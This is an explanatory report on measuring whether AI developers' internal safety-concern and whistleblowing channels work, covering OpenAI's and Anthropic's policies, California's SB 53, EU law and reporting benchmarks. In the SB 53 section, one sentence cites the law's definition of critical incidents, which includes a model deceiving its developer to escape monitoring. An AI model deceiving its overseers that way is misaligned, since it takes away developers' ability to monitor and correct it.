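# Measuring whether internal safety-concern channels at AI developers work

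## What is an internal safety-concern channel, and what would it mean for one to work?

An internal safety-concern channel is a way for people who work for a company to tell someone inside it that something looks dangerous. They may report to a manager, a compliance team, a hotline or a board committee. Hospitals and banks have long had such channels. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now have them too, and promise staff that nobody will suffer for using them. Anyone can read these promises, but it is much harder to find out whether people report dangerous problems through the channels and what happens when they do.

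Researchers mostly study the subject as whistleblowing. Most later work uses the definition from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), in which current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. That person can be inside or outside the organisation. *Whistleblowing systems* (Scherbarth and Behringer, 2021) reviews the literature on internal whistleblowing and counts only reports that bypass the regular hierarchy, for example through a confidential hotline, an ombudsperson or the audit department. This excludes reports to a line manager. At an AI developer it would probably exclude most concerns, since staff argue about safety in research meetings and launch reviews long before anyone thinks of a hotline. A definition that fits these companies therefore counts the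 manager as an internal channel. A concern becomes a formal report only when someone enters it in the company's case system, which obliges somebody to review it.

The people who might use a channel include the researchers who train a model, the engineers who build its safeguards and the contractors the company pays to attack it to find weaknesses. They matter because a model exists for some time before anyone outside can examine it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that developers typically run their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. During internal use, a model may have access to the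 company's code and training infrastructure, while outside testers and users know little or nothing about it.

The gap has not closed since. In November, Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. These doubts do not prove that the models are dangerous, but they rest on evidence that hardly anyone outside the companies has access to.

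Insiders also know about decisions, such as which tests ran, who asked for more time, and who overruled whom. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) says that misconduct is hard to observe from outside, while the insiders who can observe it may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear. Transparency International's *organisations that hear their people earn their trust* cites a figure that advocates often quote, from a 2024 global study in which tips uncovered 43 percent of fraud cases, three times as many as internal audits did. The percentage covers only fraud that was eventually found, so it doesn't show how much stayed hidden. Also, unlike fraud, many safety concerns don't involve a clear breach of rules.

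### A skipped test and a weak one

Suppose a developer's rules require it to test, before releasing any new model, whether the model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. One engineer discovers that the team skipped the test to meet a launch date. A second engineer, working on another model, finds that the model passed the test but thinks the test was far too weak, because the testers spent two days on it and never seriously tried to get around the model's refusals.

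The first engineer is reporting a broken rule, and an investigator can settle the matter by looking for the test results. The second is raising a technical disagreement that no document will settle, and competent colleagues may think that two days were enough. Yet if the second engineer is right, the company is about to release a model without knowing its dangers, which is also the first engineer's worry.

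A safety concern, then, is a worry that a model, test, safeguard or decision could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. This is broader than whistleblowing as Near and Miceli understood it. They classified merely suggesting improvements to actions a member dislikes as another form of dissidence, and a company could easily classify the second engineer's concern the same way.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) draws a similar line between "Misconduct", which covers breaches of law or company policy, and "AI Safety Concerns", which cover such things as inadequate safeguards and gaps in testing. The skipped test could count as either, because intentional violations of safety policy are misconduct, but the policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. If a misconduct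 allegation is credible, an investigator tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. For a safety concern, the compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information, and OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation. That is a defensible way to treat honest disagreement among experts, but it means a review can end without anyone having ruled on whether the test was too weak.

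There are still good reasons to consider the second kind of concern. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI developers, lists among reportable matters credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. LawAI, a legal research institute, objected to a draft policy report that seemed to limit whistleblower protection for such risks to cases where a company had violated its own policies. Such a rule would give companies a reason to make fewer written commitments, because there would then be fewer violations to report.

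Formal procedures suit the second engineer badly. Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak (2026), in *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, reviewed 14 empirical studies and found that formal procedures may stifle less concrete worries, partly because staff first had to turn a complex concern into a legally verifiable document. Most of these studies were small, qualitative and British, but the difficulty they describe is general enough to apply to the engineer, whose worry that "this test is too easy" is less concrete than most.

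### From a problem to a correction

Near and Miceli divide the process into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the activity and then whether to punish the person who reported it. Measuring the process requires smaller steps, because these four decisions combine separate points at which a concern can be lost.

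In the weak-test example, the problem exists before anyone sees it, and an engineer notices it because she happens to read the logs. She then has to recognise it as something to report, and not as the usual roughness of research done in a hurry. Experience may help. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, a 2026 study of surgical departments, found that more experienced staff had higher odds of having reported an incident in the previous year. This may be because they are better at recognising reportable events, though the researchers did not test that explanation. Long experience of what counts as a bad test is scarce at an AI developer, because the field changes every few months.

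Next she decides whether to speak. According to Near and Miceli, people are more likely to do so when the matter seems serious, when they know where to report it, when they expect reporting to do some good and when they can bear the personal consequences. The expectation of doing some good may matter most. In a 1981 survey of United States federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80 percent ranked effectiveness among their two most important motives, while about 40 percent ranked protection from retaliation that highly. The survey is four decades old and covers only stated motives in one large bureaucracy, but IZA World of Labor, an economics reference site, lists similar reasons for silence: fear of the consequences, unfamiliar procedures and the belief that no action will follow. Scherbarth and Behringer, drawing on earlier research, state that most employees who observe misconduct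 keep it to themselves.

An employee who decides to raise a concern must choose where to take it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that whistleblowers usually raise a concern informally, often more than once, and that almost all of them then try an official channel before they approach the press or legislators. Reporting on whistleblowers misses employees whose managers fixed the problem quickly.

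Whoever receives the concern has to pay attention to it. The hospitals that Järvinen and colleagues reviewed commonly disregarded concerns. Someone competent then has to review the concern, and someone with authority has to order a better test or delay the release. Alternatively, the company may have more information than the engineer and decide, perhaps correctly, that the test was adequate.

Finally, a person who raises a concern may face retaliation, which is any harm done to someone at work because they raised a concern or helped an investigation. It can begin as soon as they speak up, and it also affects their colleagues. Near and Miceli argue that where earlier complaints met with retaliation, employees take the next wrongdoing as a signal not to act. *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a 2026 review, describes a process that mostly starts internally and often stalls when the organisation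 responds inadequately or retaliates.

Small losses at each step add up. Correcting a problem takes seven steps: somebody has to notice it, recognise it, decide to speak, find a route, get a hearing, get a review and obtain a fix. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five problems made it through each step. Only about 21 in 100 would be corrected (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), even though no single step would look especially bad.

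### Four tests of a working channel

A channel's success depends on detection, correction and protection. Detection means that the serious problems staff notice reach someone able to act, early enough to matter. Correction means that the company then fixes the problems that turn out to be real. Protection means that people who report, or who help an investigation, come to no harm at work because of it.

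Deterrence affects whether a problem arises at all. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes whistleblower advocates' argument that reporting speeds up detection and correction, and also leads organisations to monitor themselves because they know they could be exposed. A manager who expects someone to report a skipped test is less likely to skip it. The argument is plausible for deliberate shortcuts. It is weaker for badly designed tests, because these are usually honest mistakes, and people do not make fewer of those when a colleague might report them.

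A company can do well on one test and badly on another. If nobody reports, nobody suffers retaliation for reporting, so an unused channel scores perfectly on protection. A busy channel may bring up many problems that executives then do nothing about. Deterrence is the hardest to observe, because a channel receives fewer reports both when it deters well and when it frightens people out of reporting.

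### Why the number of reports settles so little

The number of reports is the figure that a company can most easily produce, and some evaluators read a high one as good news. U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, a research summary from an anti-corruption centre, describes one scheme that counts more reports among the successful outcomes. Others ask for more than that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) looks for figures on outcomes, timeliness, anonymity, retaliation and the satisfaction of reporters, "not just volume". The trouble with volume is a matter of arithmetic:

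reports = problems noticed × probability of reporting

Two companies with very different channels can arrive at the same number.

| | Problems noticed | Probability of reporting | Expected reports | Problems left unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| Company B | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |

Company A has more problems than Company B, and its staff are more frightened or more resigned. Eight of its problems go unreported, compared with two at Company B. The compliance team at each company finds two entries in its case system. A problem that somebody noticed but never reported leaves no entry, so each team knows how many reports it received but not how many problems staff noticed or what share of them they reported. The records alone can't separate these two factors. Dividing by headcount to get a report rate (formal reports per 100 employees per year) makes companies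 of different sizes comparable but doesn't separate the factors either.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If Company A's reports rise from two to four, its staff may have noticed twice as many problems, which would be alarming, or become twice as willing to report them, which would be excellent. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, warn that more internal reports do not necessarily indicate more problems. Numbers this small also vary by chance. If each person decides independently, Company A will receive no reports in about one year in nine, and Company B in one year in sixteen.

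The best evidence for the formula comes from English hospitals. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) compared hospitals' 2011 reporting rates with their death rates and staff survey results. Hospitals whose staff more often said they had seen an incident in the past month did not report significantly more (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hospitals that staff described as encouraging reports did report more (0.26), and those that staff described as punishing people involved in incidents reported less (−0.18). Reporting rates had no significant association with mortality, and Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use them to judge how safe a hospital is. Even the significant correlations are weak, so encouragement explains only a little of the difference between hospitals. Still,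 reporting rates were more closely related to how staff said their hospital treated reporting and the people involved in incidents than to whether staff had seen incidents.

The formula simplifies in two ways that matter for AI developers. It treats everything that staff notice as a real problem, though some reports will be mistaken. It also counts only formal reports, so an engineer who tells her manager about the weak test and gets a better one the next day counts as not having reported. A low probability of formal reporting can therefore mean either that staff are afraid to report or that they seldom need to because ordinary conversation resolves their concerns.

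Several measures are meant to separate the two factors, or at least narrow the range of possible answers. Staff surveys can measure the silence rate (of the people who saw a problem, the share who told no one able to act on it). A look-back starts from a failure the company has already confirmed and traces who knew, who reported it and what the company did. Test reports, which are invented inquiries or reports, show whether a channel receives and routes a message properly, but not whether a worried employee would have sent one. The substantiation rate, the share of reviewed reports that the company finds wholly or partly correct, helps separate real problems from mistaken ones among the reports received. The anonymous rate, the share of reports made without a name, may indicate how afraid people are. Checks on what later happens to reporters' pay, duties and jobs also provide evidence about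 the probability of reporting, because colleagues watch how reporters are treated. Comparing companies' report rates with their later lawsuits, fines or accidents adds evidence from outside the case system, but this requires many companies and many years, and only a few companies build the most capable AI models.

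## What do AI developers promise, and what does the law make them record?

All of these measures depend on records in a developer's case system, which outsiders can't see. But outsiders can work out from the developer's policies and the law what those records should contain. For example, a company that promises to acknowledge a report within two days has to record when the report arrived and when it replied to know whether it kept the promise.

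Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their policies on raising concerns to examine here. OpenAI released its policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer version on 12 January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish these policies.

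### Anthropic: reports about one policy

Anthropic's published procedure covers only noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Staff can report by email or through an anonymous hotline. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports originally went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy and was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer went to Anthropic's president. Other kinds of misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic revised the procedure in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. It added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations.

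Anthropic makes further commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026 and has amended several times since. Staff can now choose among several people to receive a report, at least one of them an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient is a board member. The officer also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, so without a second recipient, an engineer who discovered a skipped test might have to tell the person who approved the launch.

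Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, to take corrective action if it substantiates the report, and to "document the report and our findings". It also says it updates the board every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". Directors need to hear about both kinds of report to work out a substantiation rate. When a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly and says it "may" notify the public.

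Anthropic has also promised some checks on the channel. Its reporting policy provides for periodic tests of the hotline, which should leave a log of what the testers sent and what happened to it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the board received all four updates without asking whether anyone had kept quiet about a serious problem. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, but had no details of what the company measures.

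Anthropic's policy doesn't count an informal conversation as a report. There is a sensible reason for this, since people should be able to ask whether something breaks the rules without setting off an investigation. But suppose the engineer who found the skipped test asks informally whether it matters, and a colleague wrongly reassures her. If nobody logs the inquiry, the next quarterly update could be accurate and still omit the quarter's most important safety problem.

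The engineer with the weak test has a different problem, because two days of half-hearted testing may comply with the RSP. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for potential RSP violations. She would probably use the forum. A post there might well lead someone to run a better test, perhaps sooner than an investigation would. But the quarterly updates cover potential noncompliance, so the board would hear about her concern only if someone classified it that way.

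### OpenAI: deadlines for misconduct, a review for safety

OpenAI's policy is broader: it applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, and it covers safety concerns as well as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the January revision that its Integrity Line, an anonymous 24-hour hotline, dates from April 2024. The compliance team manages the line, tracks each concern and can exchange messages with anonymous reporters. OpenAI says it cannot identify them from a report's metadata.

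OpenAI sets out a timetable for handling misconduct reports. If an employee reports on Monday 1 June that a colleague deliberately falsified a safety test, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report by Wednesday 3 June. Someone then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and other partners, and then with the appropriate manager, who has to agree on the outcome. The employee should have an update by 1 July, "absent extenuating circumstances". Each step should leave a dated entry, and anyone with access could use the entries to calculate the closure time.

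In some cases, OpenAI "may" contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask about retaliation and offer support. Its examples are cases of retaliation, discrimination, harassment and hostile workplaces. The list isn't exhaustive, but OpenAI doesn't promise to contact someone who reports a falsified test.

These deadlines all appear under the heading of misconduct. The section on safety concerns sets no deadline for an acknowledgement, an update or a conclusion, and it doesn't mention a later check for retaliation. The compliance team may escalate a concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. A person who reports anonymously will hear when the review is over. The same team runs the hotline for both kinds of report, so it may well answer safety concerns just as quickly. But if it were slow, the engineer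 with the weak test could not point to a deadline that OpenAI had missed.

Her case file would also look different, because OpenAI does not treat the review as a formal investigation. It might list whom the compliance team consulted and where it sent the concern, but include no finding on the test, which makes a substantiation rate hard to apply.

Many safety concerns at OpenAI will never have a file. The company encourages staff to raise them first through "normal business channels", such as research discussions and launch reviews, because judging them takes a lot of context. It expects managers to escalate issues promptly through the reporting pathways, but a manager who thinks the discussion settled the matter has little reason to do so. OpenAI may have even fewer records of contractors' concerns, because it asks contractors to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves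 OpenAI employees or an emergency. Some records will therefore be in another company's files.

### What AIWI found missing

AIWI had assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy with a group of whistleblowing experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. AIWI's preliminary assessment was that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of the 13, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. It welcomed the compliance team's central role, because the legal team, which had been heavily involved before, has a duty to protect the company. It also welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines, but did not mention that the deadlines are in the misconduct procedure.

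Of the gaps AIWI lists, the lack of monitoring matters most for measuring the channel. The policy includes no performance indicators and does not commit OpenAI to reporting regularly on the channel's use to the board, employees or the public. OpenAI may notify its board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct allegations and may escalate a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but it decides this case by case. Directors who saw only the escalated cases would not know how many others there had been.

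AIWI also found no way for a reporter to appeal the outcome, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It could not tell how independent the compliance team is of the legal department, HR and executives. The promise to obtain a reporter's consent before revealing their identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union. OpenAI does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. Even a company that keeps excellent records can use that privilege to withhold some of them from an employee who sues for retaliation.

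AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them into a document for employees. The same may be true of Anthropic. But an employee deciding whether to speak up can judge only from the written policy and the experience of colleagues.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties from 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers may not retaliate against covered employees for protected disclosures or use contracts to prevent those disclosures. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and must also run an internal process for anonymous reports.

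The law requires the company to send the person who made a report monthly updates on the status of the investigation and on what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, the company must also share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. The wording suggests that directors should see what people reported and how the company answered, not just a count of cases.

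SB 53 doesn't say that a company must keep a case file, though it can hardly comply without one. The law doesn't require a log of employee reports, set a retention period for them, or make companies calculate or publish a figure. Its five-year retention rule covers passages that developers redact from published safety documents, not employee reports. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to failures such as not publishing a required document or not reporting a serious incident. They don't apply to the duty to run an anonymous channel, which is in a different part of the law, the Labor Code. Enforcing that duty probably depends mostly on employees who are willing to sue.

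The law also protects fewer people than its purpose might suggest. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but a product engineer who notices that a test is missing may not. Contractors do not qualify, including those whom companies pay to attack their models. An analysis by the California Legislature lists their removal from the whistleblower protections among the changes to the bill.

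Employees outside SB 53's definition can still rely on an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that this section protects California workers who report a violation of law to the government or within their company, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 was partly meant to fill this gap, but it does so only for employees who meet its definition.

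The skipped test is the easier case. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework called for the test, skipping it broke the law, and section 1102.5 protects the engineer even if she isn't a covered employee. The weak test may not have broken any law. In that case, the second engineer would be protected only if she were a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Her concern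 is about a biological weapon, so she might meet the standard. But she knows only that nobody tested the model properly, and that alone doesn't show it is dangerous.

Covered employees can qualify for the anonymous channel more easily than for protection from retaliation. The company must accept a disclosure from a covered employee who believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, while the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause". Someone with an honest but thinly supported worry could be entitled to use the channel and then struggle to prove a right to protection if their manager found out about the disclosure.

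AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with SB 53 and found that it did not explicitly commit to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, annual notice to employees of their rights, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. Annual notice is more than the law requires, because a developer can instead display a permanent notice in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff. If it chooses annual notice, it must send it in writing and have every covered employee acknowledge it. The missing monthly updates are a more serious omission. OpenAI promises one update within 30 days and a message at the end, but for safety concerns it promises only the message at the end. These omissions don't show that OpenAI breaks the law, since it may send the updates anyway. In OpenAI's favour, AIWI also noted that the policy opens the anonymous line to all staff,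 not just covered employees.

It is unclear which Anthropic channel the law applies to. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and says it uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Yet it describes the anonymous channel as being for potential violations of the RSP. An employee who wanted to report a breach of the legally binding framework would have to guess whether the same channel accepts such reports, unless Anthropic explains this to its staff in a policy it hasn't published.

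SB 53 also gives developers an indirect reason to keep good records about the people who report. In a lawsuit, the employee must show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a company that relies on such an exception will want performance reviews that predate the report.

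The only public figures that SB 53 requires on employee reports will come from California's Attorney General, who must produce an anonymised summary of reports from covered employees every year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will cover reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, and the law doesn't require companies to pass on the ones they receive internally. A low number of reports in the summary would be as ambiguous as a low count of internal reports.

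### Europe, Congress and the stock exchanges

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is more explicit about records. Companies with at least 50 workers must keep a record of every report they receive through their internal channels. They must acknowledge each report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the person who made it what they have done or plan to do. This timetable is slower than OpenAI's own for misconduct reports, but it is binding, and companies must give reasons for their response.

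The EU's AI Act extended the directive to cover breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, so the engineer with the weak two-day test could argue that it broke the law. In California, she would have to argue that the test created a catastrophic danger.

However, OpenAI applies its European terms only in EU member states where it has 50 or more employees, so they don't cover someone in San Francisco. The terms protect former employees, job applicants and contractors as well as current staff. They also state that the law may protect someone who goes public after an earlier report led to no appropriate action within the legal time limits. The dates in a case file can therefore help determine whether an employee can safely talk to a journalist, which gives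 the company its own reason to respond on time.

The United States has no federal law of this kind for AI. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover safety concerns that existing statutes miss, but Congress had not enacted it when AIWI wrote in January 2026. As introduced, it would protect people from retaliation but not require companies to keep records of internal reports.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the board audit committees of companies listed on American stock exchanges to set up procedures for receiving, retaining and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to submit these concerns confidentially and anonymously. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are both listed, so both should have a working hotline and a file of complaints that reaches the board, even though AIWI could find no published whistleblowing policy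 for their AI work. The duty covers only accounting and auditing, so it would not apply to a concern about a weak biological-weapons test. But these companies can hardly argue that it is impractical to keep orderly records of anonymous complaints and show them to directors.

Employees of listed companies can also lose a legal protection by relying only on the internal channel. As AIWI warns, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the anti-retaliation protection of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, does not cover people who report only inside the company. To qualify, they must also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

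Together, the policies and laws imply that developers already hold a fair amount of material, though any one developer may not hold all of it.

| Record | Who should have it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A file on each report and its outcome | Anthropic, for potential RSP violations; OpenAI, for concerns that reach its compliance team; companies under the EU directive | Informal conversations, and concerns that a manager settles |
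| Dates of receipt and acknowledgement | OpenAI, for misconduct (2 business days); companies under the EU directive (7 days) | OpenAI sets no deadline for safety concerns |
| Updates sent to the reporter | Large developers under SB 53 (monthly); OpenAI, for misconduct (within 30 days); companies under the EU directive (within 3 months) | SB 53 covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of its own rules |
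| Quarterly papers for directors | Anthropic; large developers under SB 53 | Neither has to publish them |
| Notes of later checks for retaliation | OpenAI, for some cases, 30 to 45 days after closure | The checks are optional, and the examples do not include safety concerns |
| Proof that staff received notice of their rights | Frontier developers under SB 53 | Whether staff understand or trust the channel |
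| Results of hotline tests and yearly procedural reviews | Anthropic | Problems that nobody reported |
| Pay, performance and dismissal records of people who reported | Any employer, which would need them to defend a retaliation claim | No rule makes the company compare reporters with their colleagues |
| Complaints about accounting and auditing | Companies listed in the United States | AI safety |

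## What does the number of reports show?

Anyone who obtained a developer's records would probably start by counting the reports, and then ask whether the count was high or low. The usual source for comparison is NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, and pools its customers' records every year. The latest edition covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees in total.

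NAVEX calculates each organisation's report rate and takes the median, so that a few very busy hotlines don't dominate the result. In 2025 the median was a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees. Dividing all the reports by all the employees gives about 3.1 per 100. The median was around 1.40 before the pandemic, fell to 1.26 in 2021 and reached 1.57 in both 2023 and 2024.

NAVEX leaves out every organisation that received fewer than 10 reports in the year. This is statistically reasonable, since percentages based on three or four reports mean very little, but it removes the quietest channels, which matter most here. It also skews the data for small companies. A company with 500 employees needs a rate of at least 2.0 reports per 100 employees to reach 10 reports, so every company of that size in the data is above the overall median. In an appendix, NAVEX uses invented numbers to show how dropping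 low values can raise a median even when the underlying figures have fallen.

Reporting rates vary widely between organisations. The middle half receive 0.71 to 4.36 reports per 100 employees, and the middle 80 percent receive 0.3 to 13.6. A developer with 4,000 employees would be in the middle half if it received anywhere from about 28 to 174 reports a year.

Some of the spread is associated with region and ownership. NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives medians of 1.86 for organisations based in North America, 0.83 for Asia-Pacific and 0.77 for Europe. The median was 1.94 for privately held companies and 1.19 for public ones. The gap between North America and Europe probably doesn't reflect an equally large difference in wrongdoing or in how trusting staff are. Europeans may, for example, take more of their grievances to a union or works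 council. Because 82 percent of the reports came from North America, the global median largely reflects organisations there.

### Mostly personnel matters

Nearly half of the 2025 reports (47.8 percent) concerned workplace conduct, which includes discrimination, harassment, rudeness, pay and other human resources matters. Another 7.2 percent concerned the environment, health and safety, mostly hazards to staff, such as unsafe equipment. Product quality and safety, the category closest to a worry about a dangerous model, made up 0.69 percent, or about 16,000 of the 2.37 million reports. A few more safety concerns are probably in the residual category of "other business integrity" (23.1 percent), where NAVEX puts complaints about the quality of patient care.

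A report rate depends heavily on how readily staff take personnel complaints to the channel. NAVEX found that at the organisations with the lowest rates, a much smaller share of reports concerned workplace conduct than at other organisations, and a much larger share concerned accounting. Their employees may think the hotline is only for reporting fraud. An AI developer whose staff take complaints about their managers to a separate HR team could have a very low rate for a reason unrelated to safety.

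### Trouble or trust

The number of reports depends on both how many problems there are and how willing staff are to report them. A high count can therefore mean that there are more problems or that staff trust the channel more. A low count can mean that there are fewer problems, but also that staff are more afraid to report them, have never heard of the channel, or made reports that nobody recorded.

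NAVEX says that "more reporting is generally a good thing" because it shows that people trust the system and use it. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has an interest in this view, though the view may still be right. Its explanation for the dip in reporting during the pandemic, that employees feared drawing attention to themselves in uncertain times, is less convincing. People working from home also saw less of their colleagues and had less to report. And the rate was the highest on record in 2025, which NAVEX also describes as a year of economic uncertainty and restructuring.

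Deciding which reading is right requires evidence beyond the number of reports. Stubben and Welch looked for it in companies' later lawsuits. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, looked at how companies ran their programmes. For *Insights from the ASIC whistleblower questionnaire* (ASIC, 2025), it set quotas for industry, size and stock-market listing, chose companies mostly at random to fill them, and asked 47 questions about policies, training, investigations and results. The 134 companies that answered had received 8,095 disclosures between July 2024 and June 2025, and 13 companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of them. The median rate was 0.22 disclosures per 100 employees.

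Companies with more mature practices generally had higher rates. The differences are clearest among those with 5,000 or more employees:

| Practice at companies with 5,000 or more employees | Median disclosures per 100 employees |
|---|---|
| Regular training about the programme | 0.45 |
| Training only when people join | 0.19 |
| No training | 0.05 |
| Asked staff for feedback in the past year | 0.59 |
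| Did not ask | 0.25 |
| Dedicated web page for reports | 0.45 |
| No such page | 0.25 |

Training staff to use a hotline is unlikely to make a company more corrupt, so these figures support the trust reading. They are the study's best evidence that a higher count can be a good sign.

They have several weaknesses, though. ASIC did not verify the answers. A company that has just been through a scandal may both give more training and have more to report. Web pages also record reports automatically, while a manager may never record a concern raised in conversation, so better counting may explain some of the difference. Only about 11 of the 134 companies, counting all sizes, gave no training, so the figure of 0.05 comes from a handful of companies at most.

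ASIC's comparison between industries is even weaker. It scored each industry on practices it had picked because companies with those practices received more disclosures, so some of the correlation it reports comes from how it chose the practices. Mining had the highest score and the highest median rate (1.41), and healthcare had the lowest score and a low rate (0.12). But manufacturing had the third-highest score of 13 industries and the second-lowest rate (0.05).

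Thirty of the companies had received no disclosures. ASIC says this can have innocent causes, because a company may be small, carry little risk, or resolve issues early without the formal channel. Seventeen of the 30 had fewer than 1,000 employees, so chance may explain many of those zeros. Chance can't easily explain the zeros at the two companies with at least 5,000 employees, since a company of 5,000 would expect 11 disclosures a year at the median rate and would practically never have none. ASIC encourages companies with few or no disclosures to ask whether staff know about the programme and trust it, whether reporting is easy and safe, and whether the company records disclosures correctly.

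### Why aviation wants more reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

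The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000.

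Pilots have a selfish reason to use it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, if a pilot accidentally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within 10 days, the FAA may still find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate. This waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes identifying details from the report, returns the strip with the pilot's name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original. According to NASA, the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

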